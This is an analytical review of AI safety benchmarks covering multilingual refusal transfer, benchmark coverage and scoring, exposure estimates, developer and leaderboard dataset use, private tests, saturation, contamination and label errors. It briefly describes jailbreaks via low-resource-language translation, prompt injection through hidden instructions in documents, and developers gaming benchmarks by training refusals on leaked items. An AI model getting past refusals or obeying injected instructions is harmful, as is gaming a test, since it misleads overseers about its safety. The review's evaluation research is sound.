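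Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, directly tested whether refusal training in some languages transfers to others. They took the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 ("8B" and "70B" in the table), which other developers had modified to stop refusing, and trained them to refuse again with examples in different sets of languages. They then tested each model on 1,400 harmful prompts in each of 12 European languages. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses in three of these languages.

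| Training languages | 8B, English | 8B, Slovak | 8B, Slovenian | 70B, English | 70B, Slovak | 70B, Slovenian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 | 62.1 | 58.2 | 81.1 | 72.1 | 73.3 |
| English only | 0.9 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 13.5 | 19.8 |
| Six high-resource languages | 0.6 | 5.0 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 11.1 |
| All 12 languages | 1.2 | 9.2 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

English-only training carried over well to other languages in the smaller model. In the larger model, it left almost no English responses unsafe, but about one in five Slovenian responses were still unsafe. The 12-language training set was 12 times as large as the English one, which may explain some of its advantage. But the six-language set was six times as large as the English one, and training on it still left 11% of Slovenian responses unsafe.

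Transfer also varied between models in *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026). After training on high-resource languages only, Gemma-2-9B gave unsafe responses to 1.2% of the prompts in a multilingual version of AdvBench, and Qwen3-8B to 5.9%. On MultiJail, Qwen3-8B gave unsafe responses to 23.4% of the prompts.

The gap between languages seems to have narrowed since 2023, when translating harmful requests into low-resource languages got past GPT-4's refusals 79% of the time. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* reports a small, newer test in which 75 English prompts produced no unsafe responses and 375 prompts in five other languages produced 35 (9%). The two tests used different prompts and models, and the newer one used software for both translation and scoring, so they give only a rough idea of the progress.

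Zhang and colleagues found that 22 of their 61 model configurations had their highest rate of unsafe responses in English, including all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok. They also corrected for cases where Grok seemed safer in other languages only because it had failed to understand the prompt, which changed its unsafe rate by less than one percentage point.

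## Which harms are tested and how they are scored

A dataset in the right language can still test the wrong harm, or give trivial and disastrous failures the same score. The five purposes in the SafetyPrompts catalogue are too broad to show either problem. Yu and colleagues examined 210 safety benchmarks in more detail, recording what kind of risk each one tests and how it scores responses.

### Selection and coding of the 210 benchmarks

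Yu and colleagues searched the main conferences on machine learning, language technology and AI fairness, along with a preprint library. A paper matched if its title or abstract contained "benchmark" and a term such as "safety", "bias", "privacy" or "adversarial". They then read the abstracts and kept papers in English that introduced a benchmark related to safety.

The reviewers coded qualifying papers in batches and stopped at saturation, the point at which new material adds no new themes, instead of coding every paper. This stopping rule comes from interview research. After 160 benchmarks, further batches of 10 to 15 added no new themes, and the reviewers continued to 210 to make sure. The method is good for finding out what kinds of scoring exist but weaker for estimating percentages, because a practice has to appear only once to count as a theme. The sample wasn't random, and even a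 random sample of 210 would leave a margin of error of five or six percentage points either side of a figure like 79%.

The sample also extends well beyond language models to benchmarks for self-driving cars and face recognition, because the review counts any effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI as safety. A few entries are hard to recognise as AI safety benchmarks, such as a study of vulnerable software packages, a tool that rewrites C programs in Rust, and a paper on children's rights in the age of big data.

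Two authors first coded ten benchmarks independently and discussed their differences. The team then revised the rules and divided up the work, and a second author checked each assignment. The team reports no agreement statistic, although it asks for one in its own checklist for benchmark makers. A checker who can see the first coder's answer also tends to agree with it. The coding table may contain an accidental test of reliability, because a dataset called UnQover appears twice, under two reference numbers. The two rows differ in three of the nine columns.

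### Known and unknown risks

Yu and colleagues used the Rumsfeld matrix, a grid from risk management, to see which risks get tested. Its two axes are awareness (whether people are conscious of the risk) and understanding (whether they have evidence of how it comes about).

| | Understood | Not understood |
|---|---|---|
| People are aware of the risk | 170 known knowns, such as toxic language | 33 known unknowns, such as jailbreaks nobody has tried yet |
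| People are not aware of the risk | 5 unknown knowns, such as failure on unfamiliar data | 2 unknown unknowns, such as herd behaviour among groups of models |

"Unknown knowns" are risks that specialists elsewhere have documented but safety testers overlook. The main example is distribution shift, in which a model performs worse on data unlike its training data. Only one of the five entries, Adversarial GLUE, is a text-only test of language models. The others are a driving benchmark, a suite for models that also handle images, a method for detecting unfamiliar data, and the paper on children's rights. I wouldn't conclude much from a group this small and mixed.

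The distinction between known knowns and known unknowns is also unclear. The coding table lists TruthfulQA, BBQ and XSTest as known knowns, which seems right. It lists AdvBench and HarmBench as known unknowns, presumably because their authors published them with automated methods of searching for new attacks. But it lists JailbreakBench as a known known, even though many of its harmful prompts come from those two datasets. The category seems to depend more on what researchers did with their prompts than on the prompts themselves.

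A fixed dataset cannot deliberately test an unknown unknown, because whoever writes an item needs some idea of what might go wrong, and whoever labels it needs a definition of going wrong. Yet one of the review's two examples of testing unknown unknowns is a dataset that the review itself codes as fixed. To build it, Perez and colleagues had language models write large numbers of test questions about named behaviours, such as agreeing with whatever the user believes. Somebody had already thought of these behaviours, and the surprise came from comparing scores, which showed that some of them got worse as models got larger. Anyone who reuses the same questions today is therefore testing a known risk.

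The other example, LLMArena, has no fixed data. It lets several models interact in a shared environment, which allows more unanticipated behaviour.

A fixed set of prompts can still turn up something new if people read the responses with an open mind. A judge model told to look for one kind of harm will probably ignore anything else strange. Yu and colleagues suggest grouping responses by pattern, without preset categories, to find hazards that no one has listed. But 186 of the 210 benchmarks use fixed data, and 143 test only a single exchange, so those 143 can't detect manipulation that builds up over a long conversation. These limits of benchmarks as a tool explain the count of two unknown unknowns better than neglect by their makers does. Open-ended attacks by human testers and reports of real incidents are more natural places to look for surprises.

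### Harms named in laws and company policies

The grid sorts risks by how well people know them, but it doesn't show which particular harms have tests. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) takes its list of harms from eight government documents from the European Union, the United States and China, and from 16 AI company policies. The list is a hierarchy with 314 specific risks at the lowest level, grouped into 45 categories at the next level up.

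Zeng and colleagues compared three benchmarks with the 45 categories. HarmBench covered 12 of them, HEx-PHI 23 and SALAD-Bench 32, even though SALAD-Bench combined eight earlier datasets. Twenty-one of the categories appeared in only one of the three benchmarks or in none. All three left out automated decisions about people (on loans, for example), non-consensual nudity, discouraging people from voting or otherwise taking part in democracy, and discrimination against protected groups.

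That last gap is specific to these three benchmarks. Röttger and colleagues list 33 open datasets on bias, including BBQ, and a developer who ran one of them alongside HarmBench would partly cover discrimination. The comparison also favours its authors' own benchmark, which was built from the list of harms and so covers all of it. Still, automated decisions appear in the rules of all three jurisdictions, so their absence from three widely used benchmarks matters.

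A list of harms taken from regulations also goes out of date. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) adds 21 risks from regulations issued between 2024 and 2026. Most of them concern either security, such as theft of a model's weights and cyberattacks that an AI carries out by itself, or fake images and recordings. A dataset not updated since 2024 has no items written for these risks.

The review found that the makers of only 72 of the 210 benchmarks say what they left out. In a separate count, 79 benchmarks tie their definitions or measures to an outside standard, such as a regulation or an established framework.

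### Pass rates and severity

According to Yu and colleagues, 166 of the 210 benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or only on a pass rate, which is the share of responses that fall into one of two categories, such as harmful or harmless.

The coding table allows "partial" as an answer, and the count of 166 seems to include dozens of partial cases. One is TruthfulQA, whose multiple-choice version gives each question a fractional score. The 72 benchmarks that state their omissions seem to include only the clear cases. Counting partial answers as a yes on the first question and a no on the second makes the field look worse in both counts. Pass rates would still be the most common kind of score under a stricter count.

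A pass rate gives every failure the same weight, however severe. Suppose two models each fail 10 of 200 items, one by writing insulting poems and the other by giving working instructions for nerve gas. Both would be scored as 5% unsafe. HarmBench's headline attack success rate has this problem because it combines very different kinds of harm into one number.

Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels, for example by citing earlier research, an industry standard or a company's usage policy. In the other 22, the authors used their own judgement, let a language model assign the levels, or gave no reason. The count of 36 may be too high, because it includes TruthfulQA, which rates answers for truth rather than for how much damage they could do.

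On a five-point scale, a 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Nobody has tied toxicity scores to a real-world quantity, the way temperature scales are tied to fixed points such as the freezing point of water. A drop from 0.48 to 0.23 therefore doesn't show that users suffer half as much harm.

AIR-BENCH 2024 grades responses on a three-level scale, but its main result counts only refusals. GPT-4o gives each response 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for an ambiguous or evasive answer, and 0 for real help, even if the help comes with an ethical disclaimer. Its scores agreed well with human scores (kappa of 0.86). The main result is the refusal rate, the share of responses that score 1, so an evasive answer counts the same as full instructions. The scale also measures how much the model helped, not how harmful the help was.

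### From refusal rates to real use

Another weakness of pass rates is that people make some harmful requests far more often than others. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

A rough estimate of how often a query leads to harmful content in a given category is the product of two factors. The first is the share of harmful requests in that category that the model fails to refuse, and the second is the share of real queries that fall into that category.

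Their worked example uses Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. The refusal rates come from the public AIR-BENCH 2024 leaderboard. The prevalences come from *WildChat* (2024), a collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share. OpenAI's moderation filter had sorted these conversations by type of content.

The main table in the current version of the review, from August 2026, contains an error. It gives violence a refusal rate of 0.806 and a result of 1.15 × 10⁻², and sexual content a rate of 0.848 and a result of 1.2 × 10⁻³. Neither result follows from its row. Multiplying out the printed numbers gives about 1.5 × 10⁻³ for violence and 9 × 10⁻³ for sexual content, but those values are wrong too. A larger table in the appendix, with 20 models, shows what happened: the two refusal rates are in each other's rows, and so are the two results, while the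 prevalences are where they should be. These are the corrected values:

| Harm | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Calibrated frequency | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 11 |
| Hate | 0.951 | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 69 |
| Violence | 0.848 | 7.9 × 10⁻³ | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 0.806 | 5.93 × 10⁻² | 1.15 × 10⁻² | 11,500 |

The error matters because the main text repeats it, naming violence as the harm users would encounter most often when it is actually sexual content, by a factor of almost ten. The corrected figures still support the general point that refusal rates can look fairly similar, here between 0.81 and 0.98, while the estimated exposures differ by a factor of about a thousand.

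How far to trust the estimates is another matter, because the formula rests on some large assumptions.

The biggest assumption is that WildChat's users resemble other chatbot users. They reached the chatbot through Hugging Face, so many probably work in IT, and others came from links on Reddit. They also didn't need an account, which may have attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid on a site that had their name. *WildChat* also gives figures for ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to post. The same filter flagged 5.93% of WildChat as sexual but only 0.08% of ShareGPT. Using the ShareGPT rate lowers the estimate for sexual content from 11,500 per million queries to about 155. ShareGPT isn't typical either, since people are unlikely to post their most embarrassing chats. The true figure for an ordinary chatbot could be between these two estimates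 or outside them.

The results also depend on the filter. A second filter, Detoxify, flagged 0.38% of WildChat as attacks on people's identity, nearly three times the 0.14% that OpenAI's filter flagged as hate. These two categories aren't identical, but the formula also treats WildChat and AIR-BENCH 2024 categories as matching when they differ. A filter may also flag a fight scene in a novel as violence, though people generally wouldn't want a model to refuse to write it.

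The formula also works only if the benchmark's requests are about as easy to refuse as real ones. Zeng and colleagues wrote prompts with a clearly risky intention, then added versions in unusual dialects or with appeals to authority to make them harder to refuse. Real prompts are often vague, and users may need several turns to explain what they want. The refusal rates aren't very stable either. Claude 3 Haiku's average is 89% in the original paper and 83% on the leaderboard.

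A perfect score can also make the exposure estimate too low. Claude 3 Sonnet refused every self-harm prompt, so its estimated exposure is zero. But a model that refuses 100 out of 100 independent prompts could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%, which would mean as many as 15 cases per million queries, more than the estimate for Haiku. This problem grows as models improve. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored a perfect 1.00 on violence, adult content and child sexual abuse, so the formula would estimate zero exposure for both models in all three categories.

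Yu and colleagues write that their method preserves the ranking of models. This is true within a category, because the method multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number, but the ranking can change when categories are combined. On a plain average of the four refusal rates, Claude 3 Opus (85%) beats the small version of Llama 3 (83%). On the sum of the four calibrated failure frequencies, Llama does better, with about 14 per thousand queries to Opus's 20 or so. The order changes because Opus refused fewer of the sexual prompts, and sexual content makes up nearly all of the total.

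That doesn't necessarily make Llama the safer model, because the formula doesn't account for severity. Writing erotic fiction for an adult who asked for it counts the same as encouraging a teenager's suicidal thoughts. Requests for help with a biological weapon are so rare that their calibrated frequency would be close to zero, though answering one could do more damage than all the other cases combined.

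The review therefore extends the formula to failure rate × prevalence × severity and applies it to copyright. The example is a chatbot with a thousand daily users and about 3.65 million queries a year. GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0.6% of HarmBench's copyright requests when a tester attached a known jailbreak, and about 1% of WildChat conversations contain a known jailbreak. About one takedown notice in 500 leads to a lawsuit, and a typical court award is about $32,000. Rounded to powers of ten, the product is $10,000 a year.

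The 1% is the weakest step in the calculation because there is no good figure for how many jailbreaks are about copyright, so the calculation effectively assumes that they all are. Court awards also range from a few hundred dollars to millions, which changes the result by a factor of about a hundred in either direction. Yu and colleagues present the calculation as an illustration, and it does show that the benchmark supplies only one of several inputs, which is far from the most uncertain.

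The August version adds a case in which two models differ mainly in exposure. In scenarios about a teenager's suicide attempt, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each fell short of "good" 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of potential harm was still about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more young people use OpenAI's chatbot. That estimate would help a regulator decide where to look first, but the 12.5% rate would be more useful to a parent choosing between the two models.

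### Reviews that score benchmarks against criteria

Other reviewers have drawn up lists of good practice and checked benchmarks against them. An early example, *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), scored 24 AI benchmarks on 46 practices covering a benchmark's whole life, from design onwards. Quality varied a lot, and some commonly used benchmarks had significant problems. Most of the 24 didn't report whether differences between models were statistically significant, and most were hard to replicate.

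*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) adapted a risk management process from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to examine 26 popular benchmarks. It identified 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 precautions that make a failure less likely or less serious. Its scoring system, BenchRisk, gives a benchmark credit for the precautions in place, with scores on five dimensions: comprehensiveness, intelligibility, consistency, correctness and longevity. All 26 benchmarks carried significant risk on at least one dimension.

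This approach has an advantage over a plain list of practices because it connects each precaution to a mistake a reader could make. It is also useful to include longevity, since even an excellent benchmark can be worthless two years after its release, once its items have leaked into training data.

The review by Bean and colleagues is much larger, with 445 articles, and focuses on construct validity, which is whether a benchmark measures what it should. Only about half of the benchmarks come with an argument that they do. About half test something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without a clear and uncontested definition. About 38% reuse material from older benchmarks or exams, which models may have memorised.

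All three reviews cover benchmarks in general, so their percentages may not hold for safety benchmarks in particular. There are reasons to expect safety to be worse on definitions, since people disagree more about harm than about arithmetic. (The half without a clear definition includes tests of harmlessness, but also tests of reasoning.)

Yu and colleagues turned their recommendations into a 37-item checklist and applied it to the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024, which fully met 7 items, partly met 15 and missed 15. It did well on comparing its coverage with earlier benchmarks and on stating whose values define harm. It lost marks for giving refusal rates without margins of error, for not checking whether models had seen the prompts in training, and for not involving the people affected by the harms. The score is low for a benchmark with an unusually careful account of its categories, partly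 because the checklist is demanding and includes items such as a portal where outsiders can submit new attacks.

### What a checklist can't see

A checklist mostly measures how well a dataset is documented, so a flawed process described in detail can score higher than careful work described badly. None of these checklists can establish that the labels are right. People or AI auditors have to read the items themselves to check that.

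A checklist can confirm that a harm category has a definition and a legal source, but not that refusing is the right response to a particular prompt. In one AIR-BENCH 2024 prompt, the model plays an assistant at a bank and has to decide on a $50,000 loan for a client with a credit score of 720 and an income of $75,000. The benchmark counts a plain decision as a failure because the EU's AI Act treats automated credit decisions as high-risk. But Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the model is the entire system, whereas a real bank might have an employee who reviews every decision.

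It also cannot detect that a benchmark measures the wrong thing. *Safetywashing* (2024) tested for this using scores from many models. It treated each model's results on a range of benchmarks as a point in space, found the direction along which the points varied most, and used a model's position along that direction as a measure of its general capability. On many safety benchmarks, this measure explained most of the difference between models' scores, so a developer could raise its "safety" score just by training a bigger model.

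This is a failure of discriminant validity, which requires a test of one thing to be distinguishable from tests of other things. Convergent validity requires different tests of the same thing to give similar results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats these two properties as the core of construct validity and uses correlations between scores to look for them. For example, two tests of whether models refuse dangerous requests should rank models in roughly the same order, and that order should differ from the ranking on a mathematics test. Checking this requires scores from several tests, because neither documentation nor a single benchmark can show it.

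When scores on a safety benchmark correlate with capability, the correlation weakens the claim that a better score proves a developer's safety work succeeded. The benchmark can still be useful, because more capable models may really be less likely to repeat misconceptions, which benefits their users.

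## Which datasets developers and leaderboards use

A mistake in a dataset matters more when many people rely on its scores. A catalogue gives one row each to TruthfulQA and to a set of 40 prompts that hardly anyone runs, so Röttger and colleagues also checked which datasets developers use when they release a model.

### Release reports in 2024

The researchers took the top 50 entries in the July 25, 2024 ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. Many entries were versions of the same model, so the 50 came from only 29 releases, all by companies. They then read the report for each release and noted the safety results.

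Sixteen of the 29 releases came with at least one quantitative safety result. Thirteen of those 16 used an open dataset, and eight of the 13 also used private data from the developer. The other three used only private data.

| Safety evidence in the release report | Releases |
|---|---|
| Open datasets only | 5 |
| Open datasets and private data | 8 |
| Private data only | 3 |
| No quantitative safety result | 13 |

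The three releases in the third row were Meta's Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen 2 and Microsoft's Phi 3. All three have open weights, so anyone can download and run them, but outsiders could not run the tests behind the models' safety scores.

The last row includes GPT-4o, the strongest model in the ranking. OpenAI's launch post described safety measures but gave no figures. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4o in August 2024, about two weeks after the ranking, so a count like this depends slightly on its date. The developers of some other models, including Mixtral and Command R, didn't mention safety in their release reports.

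Developers used only 14 open safety datasets across the 29 releases, and six of those were used just once. Google tested its open-weight model Gemma 2 on seven of the 14. The table shows the five most used datasets and how many of the nine benchmark suites the researchers examined also include each one.

| Dataset | Year | Releases (of 29) | Suites (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 2021 | 8 | 4 |
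| BBQ | 2021 | 6 | 3 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 2020 | 3 | 3 |
| ToxiGen | 2022 | 3 | 2 or fewer |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 2022 | 3 | 2 or fewer |

AnthropicRedTeam is a collection of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into bad behaviour. TruthfulQA and BBQ make up more than a third of all uses, so a fault in either would affect a substantial part of the public evidence on the safety of that generation of models.

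Röttger and colleagues conclude that developers use only a small fraction of the available data. Developers used 14 of the 144 datasets in the catalogue, about a tenth, but the catalogue runs to December 2024 and the ranking dates from July. An earlier version of the catalogue had 102 datasets by March 2024, which would make the share about one in seven. Even that is a little unfair to the developers, because GPT-4 was in the ranking and first came out in March 2023, before most of that year's datasets existed.

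The five most used datasets all date from 2022 or earlier, although more than two-thirds of the catalogue is newer. This is partly because people keep using familiar datasets and partly because newer ones have had less time to be adopted, but the count doesn't show how much each reason contributes.

Half of the 16 releases with safety figures reported TruthfulQA, which developers often presented as a test of capability. If those results don't count as safety results, the number of releases that used open safety data might be lower than 13.

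### Benchmark suites and leaderboards

A benchmark suite runs many datasets with shared code, and often publishes the scores as a leaderboard. Röttger and colleagues looked at nine suites. Six are general: HELM Classic and HELM Instruct from Stanford, Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, RewardBench, BIG-Bench and Eleuther AI's Evaluation Harness. The other three, TrustLLM, HELM Safety and the LLM Safety Leaderboard, focus on safety.

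The nine suites use 26 open safety datasets in total, 17 of which appear in only one suite. TruthfulQA appears in four suites. RealToxicityPrompts, BBQ, XSTest, DoNotAnswer (requests that a model should refuse) and ETHICS (moral judgements) each appear in three. TrustLLM uses 11 datasets, five of which no other suite uses. The other eight suites use an average of about four each.

The suites overlap so little that a model could do well on one and badly on another without the results conflicting. TrustLLM covers harmful instructions, bias and moral values, but not flattery of the user or knowledge of chemical weapons, both of which the Evaluation Harness tests. The LLM Safety Leaderboard tests for toxic language and obedience to harmful instructions, but not for social bias or false refusals. Leaving out false refusals is a serious flaw in a ranking, because a model that refuses everything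 would do very well.

Röttger and colleagues treat this variety as a problem and call for standard tests. They want developers to use newer datasets, and they suggest adapting a shared program such as the Evaluation Harness so that anyone can run the same safety test in the same way. There is a strong case for shared code because a score depends so much on the judge and its instructions. A shared list of datasets is harder to justify, since a result is more convincing when different suites produce it with different data, and a short official list would give every developer the same few tests to train for.

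Releases and suites also don't cover all dataset use, because researchers who study attacks and defences choose their own data. AdvBench isn't among the five datasets used most often in release reports, and at most two of the nine suites include it, yet researchers often build other datasets from it. Ranking datasets by how often they appear in release reports would therefore put AdvBench far too low.

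### Release reports in September 2026

The models in the 2024 count are now obsolete. The system cards that Anthropic and OpenAI published in early September 2026 show some of what has changed since then at two of the leading companies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with two levels of safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers what was then the company's most capable widely available model.

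The table lists the open datasets on safety or health that have their own section. The OpenAI entries are based on the chapters on model safety, robustness, health, hallucinations, alignment and monitoring.

| Open dataset | Year | Anthropic, September 1 | OpenAI, September 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 2021 | Under bias and integrity | No section |
| MASK | 2025 | Under honesty | No section |
| HealthBench | 2025 | Under capabilities | Under health |

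MASK tests whether a model will state things it doesn't believe when pressured. HealthBench is OpenAI's set of health conversations, with grading criteria written by doctors.

Neither card has a section on TruthfulQA, the most popular dataset in 2024, or on RealToxicityPrompts or ToxiGen. BBQ is the only one of the old top five with a section. Anthropic seems to include it regularly, since other Claude system cards also have a BBQ section between political bias and election integrity. OpenAI has no heading about social bias in those chapters.

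HealthBench, like TruthfulQA in 2024, is hard to classify as a test of safety or ability. Anthropic groups it with tests of ability, alongside coding and life sciences, while OpenAI includes it in a document mainly about safety. OpenAI's chapters therefore have a section on an open safety dataset only if the definition is loose enough to include HealthBench, which OpenAI made itself.

Later documents follow the same pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from October 7, and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from October 26, both have sections on HealthBench and another test, MentalHealthBench. OpenAI and Anthropic released newer models in November, described in *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the table is current only as of September.

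Two companies are too small a sample to replace the 2024 count of 29 releases. Both sell access to proprietary models and have large safety teams and huge numbers of user conversations from which to build tests. A small developer of open-weight models has neither, and may still depend on free datasets. Developers also differed widely in the 2024 count, which recorded seven open datasets for Gemma 2 and none for Llama 3.

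### Private test sets

OpenAI's main safety results in September 2026 come from its Production Benchmarks, a set of conversations that represent difficult examples from real use of its products. OpenAI introduced them because models had started to score too well on its earlier "Standard" tests. The score is the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within company policy. OpenAI runs the test without the extra filters that protect the finished product.

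These items are clearly more realistic than most open data, and a company with hundreds of millions of users is in the best position to collect them. Some of OpenAI's other tests use long conversations about self-harm or violence in which no single message reveals what the user intends, and very few open datasets include anything similar.

When a company keeps a test set private, outsiders can't check it for wrong labels or near-duplicates. They also can't check the company's scores by running the test themselves. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores on September 22, nearly three weeks after publication, because it had run the test with a wrong setting. Independent researchers with access to the model could have caught that mistake because they have the same questions. Only OpenAI could have caught it on the Production Benchmarks, which are private.

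OpenAI built the Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly, which makes a newer model look like a bigger improvement than it is. Suppose two models are equally safe and each fails on 5% of prompts, but on different ones. On a test made entirely of the first model's failures, the first model would score 0% and the second 100%. Real tests are less extreme, but they are biased in the same direction.

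OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks consists of prompts that attacking models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI says this is why lower scores from GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol are to be expected. It also warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Readers can't tell from these warnings how much of the gain from one model to the next would remain on a neutral set of prompts.

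Private tests sometimes show a new model doing worse than earlier ones. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. A company that only wanted good publicity could have dropped or changed that test.

OpenAI and Anthropic also report on tests that involve outsiders. OpenAI worked with Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attacks, to test for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to hijack the model. Anthropic reports an external benchmark for prompt injection. If an outside body gave every developer the same test, kept the items secret from them, and let somebody inspect those items, it would remove some of the trade-off between secrecy and trust.

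### Five benchmark developers on their own work

Release reports show which scores companies publish, but not which ones they use to make decisions. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked five people who build safety benchmarks about this, interviewing each for about an hour on Zoom between November 2025 and January 2026. Four worked in industry and one at a university, and their benchmarks covered subjects such as mental health, toxicity and bias. Three members of the research team then read all the transcripts and grouped the statements by theme.

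The five interviewees named the usual purposes of safety benchmarks, which are to measure progress and compare models across companies. One added that an independent benchmark could hold developers to account. But most had little idea whether anyone used their benchmarks in these ways. One had put a benchmark on Hugging Face and presented it at a conference, but still didn't know whether any developer had adopted it.

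The industry participants didn't use published benchmarks for their own safety decisions. They relied on deliberate attacks, logs of user conversations and user feedback, and they constantly changed these internal tests. One described published safety benchmarks as part of a company's public relations, because a bad score has no particular consequences. Another worried that these benchmarks give developers a false sense of safety.

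This fits with the September 2026 system cards, in which private tests do most of the work. It also suggests a way to read Anthropic's BBQ section. A company can publish a score for the sake of outside readers without giving it much weight in the decision to release a model. (Anthropic may well give it weight. Its system card is evidence of publication, not of how the company decided.)

Only one of the five developers regularly updated a benchmark after publication. The other four had never done so and had no plans to. Their reasons were mostly practical, such as cost, the difficulty of getting new data and the lack of reward. One developer had meant to maintain his benchmark but gave up because he had no sign that anyone was using it.

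Five interviews can't show how common any of this is, but they are better evidence of why it happens. Li and colleagues found participants through professional contacts and social media, and people may describe their work as more careful than it is. The claim about industry rests on four people at unnamed companies. The interviews show that a benchmark can go without maintenance even when its author knows about its faults, and they suggest that the same could happen to many others. In earlier interviews that Li and colleagues cite, practitioners who use benchmarks also often considered them insufficient for making decisions.

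The researchers wanted to discuss how the meaning of concepts such as "harmful" changes over time, and they told participants that leaks of test items into training data were not the subject. Participants brought up leaks anyway, along with tests on which every model now scores near the top, which makes the result stronger than the sample size suggests. They evidently ran into these two problems more often than changes in meaning.

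### When to retire a dataset

It can be sensible to keep an old dataset because it costs almost nothing to run, whereas a new one can be very expensive to build. The university researcher Li and colleagues interviewed needed clinical experts for his mental health benchmark, and had to train them repeatedly and take them through several rounds of labelling.

An old dataset also lets people compare scores over time. OpenAI generally advises against comparing scores between its system cards, because its policies, graders and test data keep changing. To allow some comparison, it runs a few older models on the new tests. Outsiders can't do this, so they have to start a new series of scores after each change. BBQ's items haven't changed since 2021, so a score from 2026 can be compared with one from 2022 if the testers used the same prompts and scoring rule.

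The most common reason to drop a test is saturation, when models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer tell them apart. OpenAI dropped two of its prompt injection tests from the GPT-6 Astra card for this reason. Their replacement, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6, is also quickly approaching saturation. The success rate is already 99.99% on the half that covers users who try to override a developer's instructions. On the other half, which covers instructions hidden in outside content, it rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The failure rate, which is more informative near the maximum, fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, or by a factor of about 18.

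Keeping a test set private doesn't protect it from saturation, and it can go out of date within one or two generations of models.

Saturation has a different meaning for tests of dangerous abilities, where a high score indicates greater risk. If such a test is saturated, the developer can't say how dangerous the model is, which is worse than being unable to show further progress on a refusal test. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an online influence campaign, and the score fell in the range that the company associates with a higher level of risk. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the test appeared saturated and partly because the targets were simulated people.

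Contamination is the second big reason. Once a dataset is public, its items can end up in the text developers use to train the next model. One of the five interviewees, who had more than ten years of experience in evaluation, considered a prompt valid only until he shared it with somebody. He estimated an expiry date for each of his datasets and planned to replace the datasets.

That view is too strict for some formats. A leaked multiple-choice item can reveal the answer, which a model may then repeat without understanding the question. A leaked chat prompt usually comes without an answer, so its presence in the training data teaches the model little. But a developer could train the model to refuse those particular requests. The model would then do well on the 520 instructions in AdvBench and could still help with harmful requests outside the dataset.

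Contamination can also happen inside a company. OpenAI takes half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacking model that it kept out of training, so it can check whether the new defences work against unfamiliar attacks. A model with web access can also find the answers during the test. Anthropic's card has an appendix with a blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam, a general test of knowledge and reasoning, presumably to prevent this.

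Because both problems push scores up, a good score on an old public test means little, but a bad one is still a warning. This is a fair reason to keep running BBQ as a routine check after each round of training, though it gives little support for presenting the result as progress.

In 2024, developers used RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen in an outdated format, sentence completion, which isn't how people normally talk to chatbots. Only 9 of the 144 datasets in the catalogue have this sort of format, compared with 88 that use chat prompts, yet it accounted for two of the five datasets used most often in release reports. Röttger and colleagues add that age alone doesn't make a dataset bad.

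A test's content can also go out of date even if its format still works. A developer interviewed by Li and colleagues mentioned the recent spread of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. A medical safety test from 2021 would be unlikely to cover it.

No one is responsible for retiring open datasets. Li and colleagues point out that benchmarks have nothing comparable to the version numbers and notices that tell users of software libraries when to stop relying on an old release. OpenAI can drop its own test, but TruthfulQA remains available to anyone who wants to report a score on it. Li and colleagues propose that universities and companies agree on conditions for updating or withdrawing a benchmark, and that a body such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology collect information on who uses which benchmarks.

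Such conditions would need to account for label errors, because a test can be saturated well below 100%. If 2% of the items in a true-or-false test have the wrong answer recorded, a model that answers every question correctly will score 98%. Any model that scores higher has given the wrong answer to some of the mislabeled items.

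## Wrong labels found by checking the data again

Besides capping the score of a perfect model, wrong labels make models look more alike. Suppose a content filter sorts messages into harmful and harmless, and a share e of the test's labels is wrong at random. The filter earns credit when it and the label are both right, and also when they are both wrong. If its true accuracy is a, then

observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

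A filter that is right 95% of the time scores 89.6% on a test with 6% wrong labels (0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.06).

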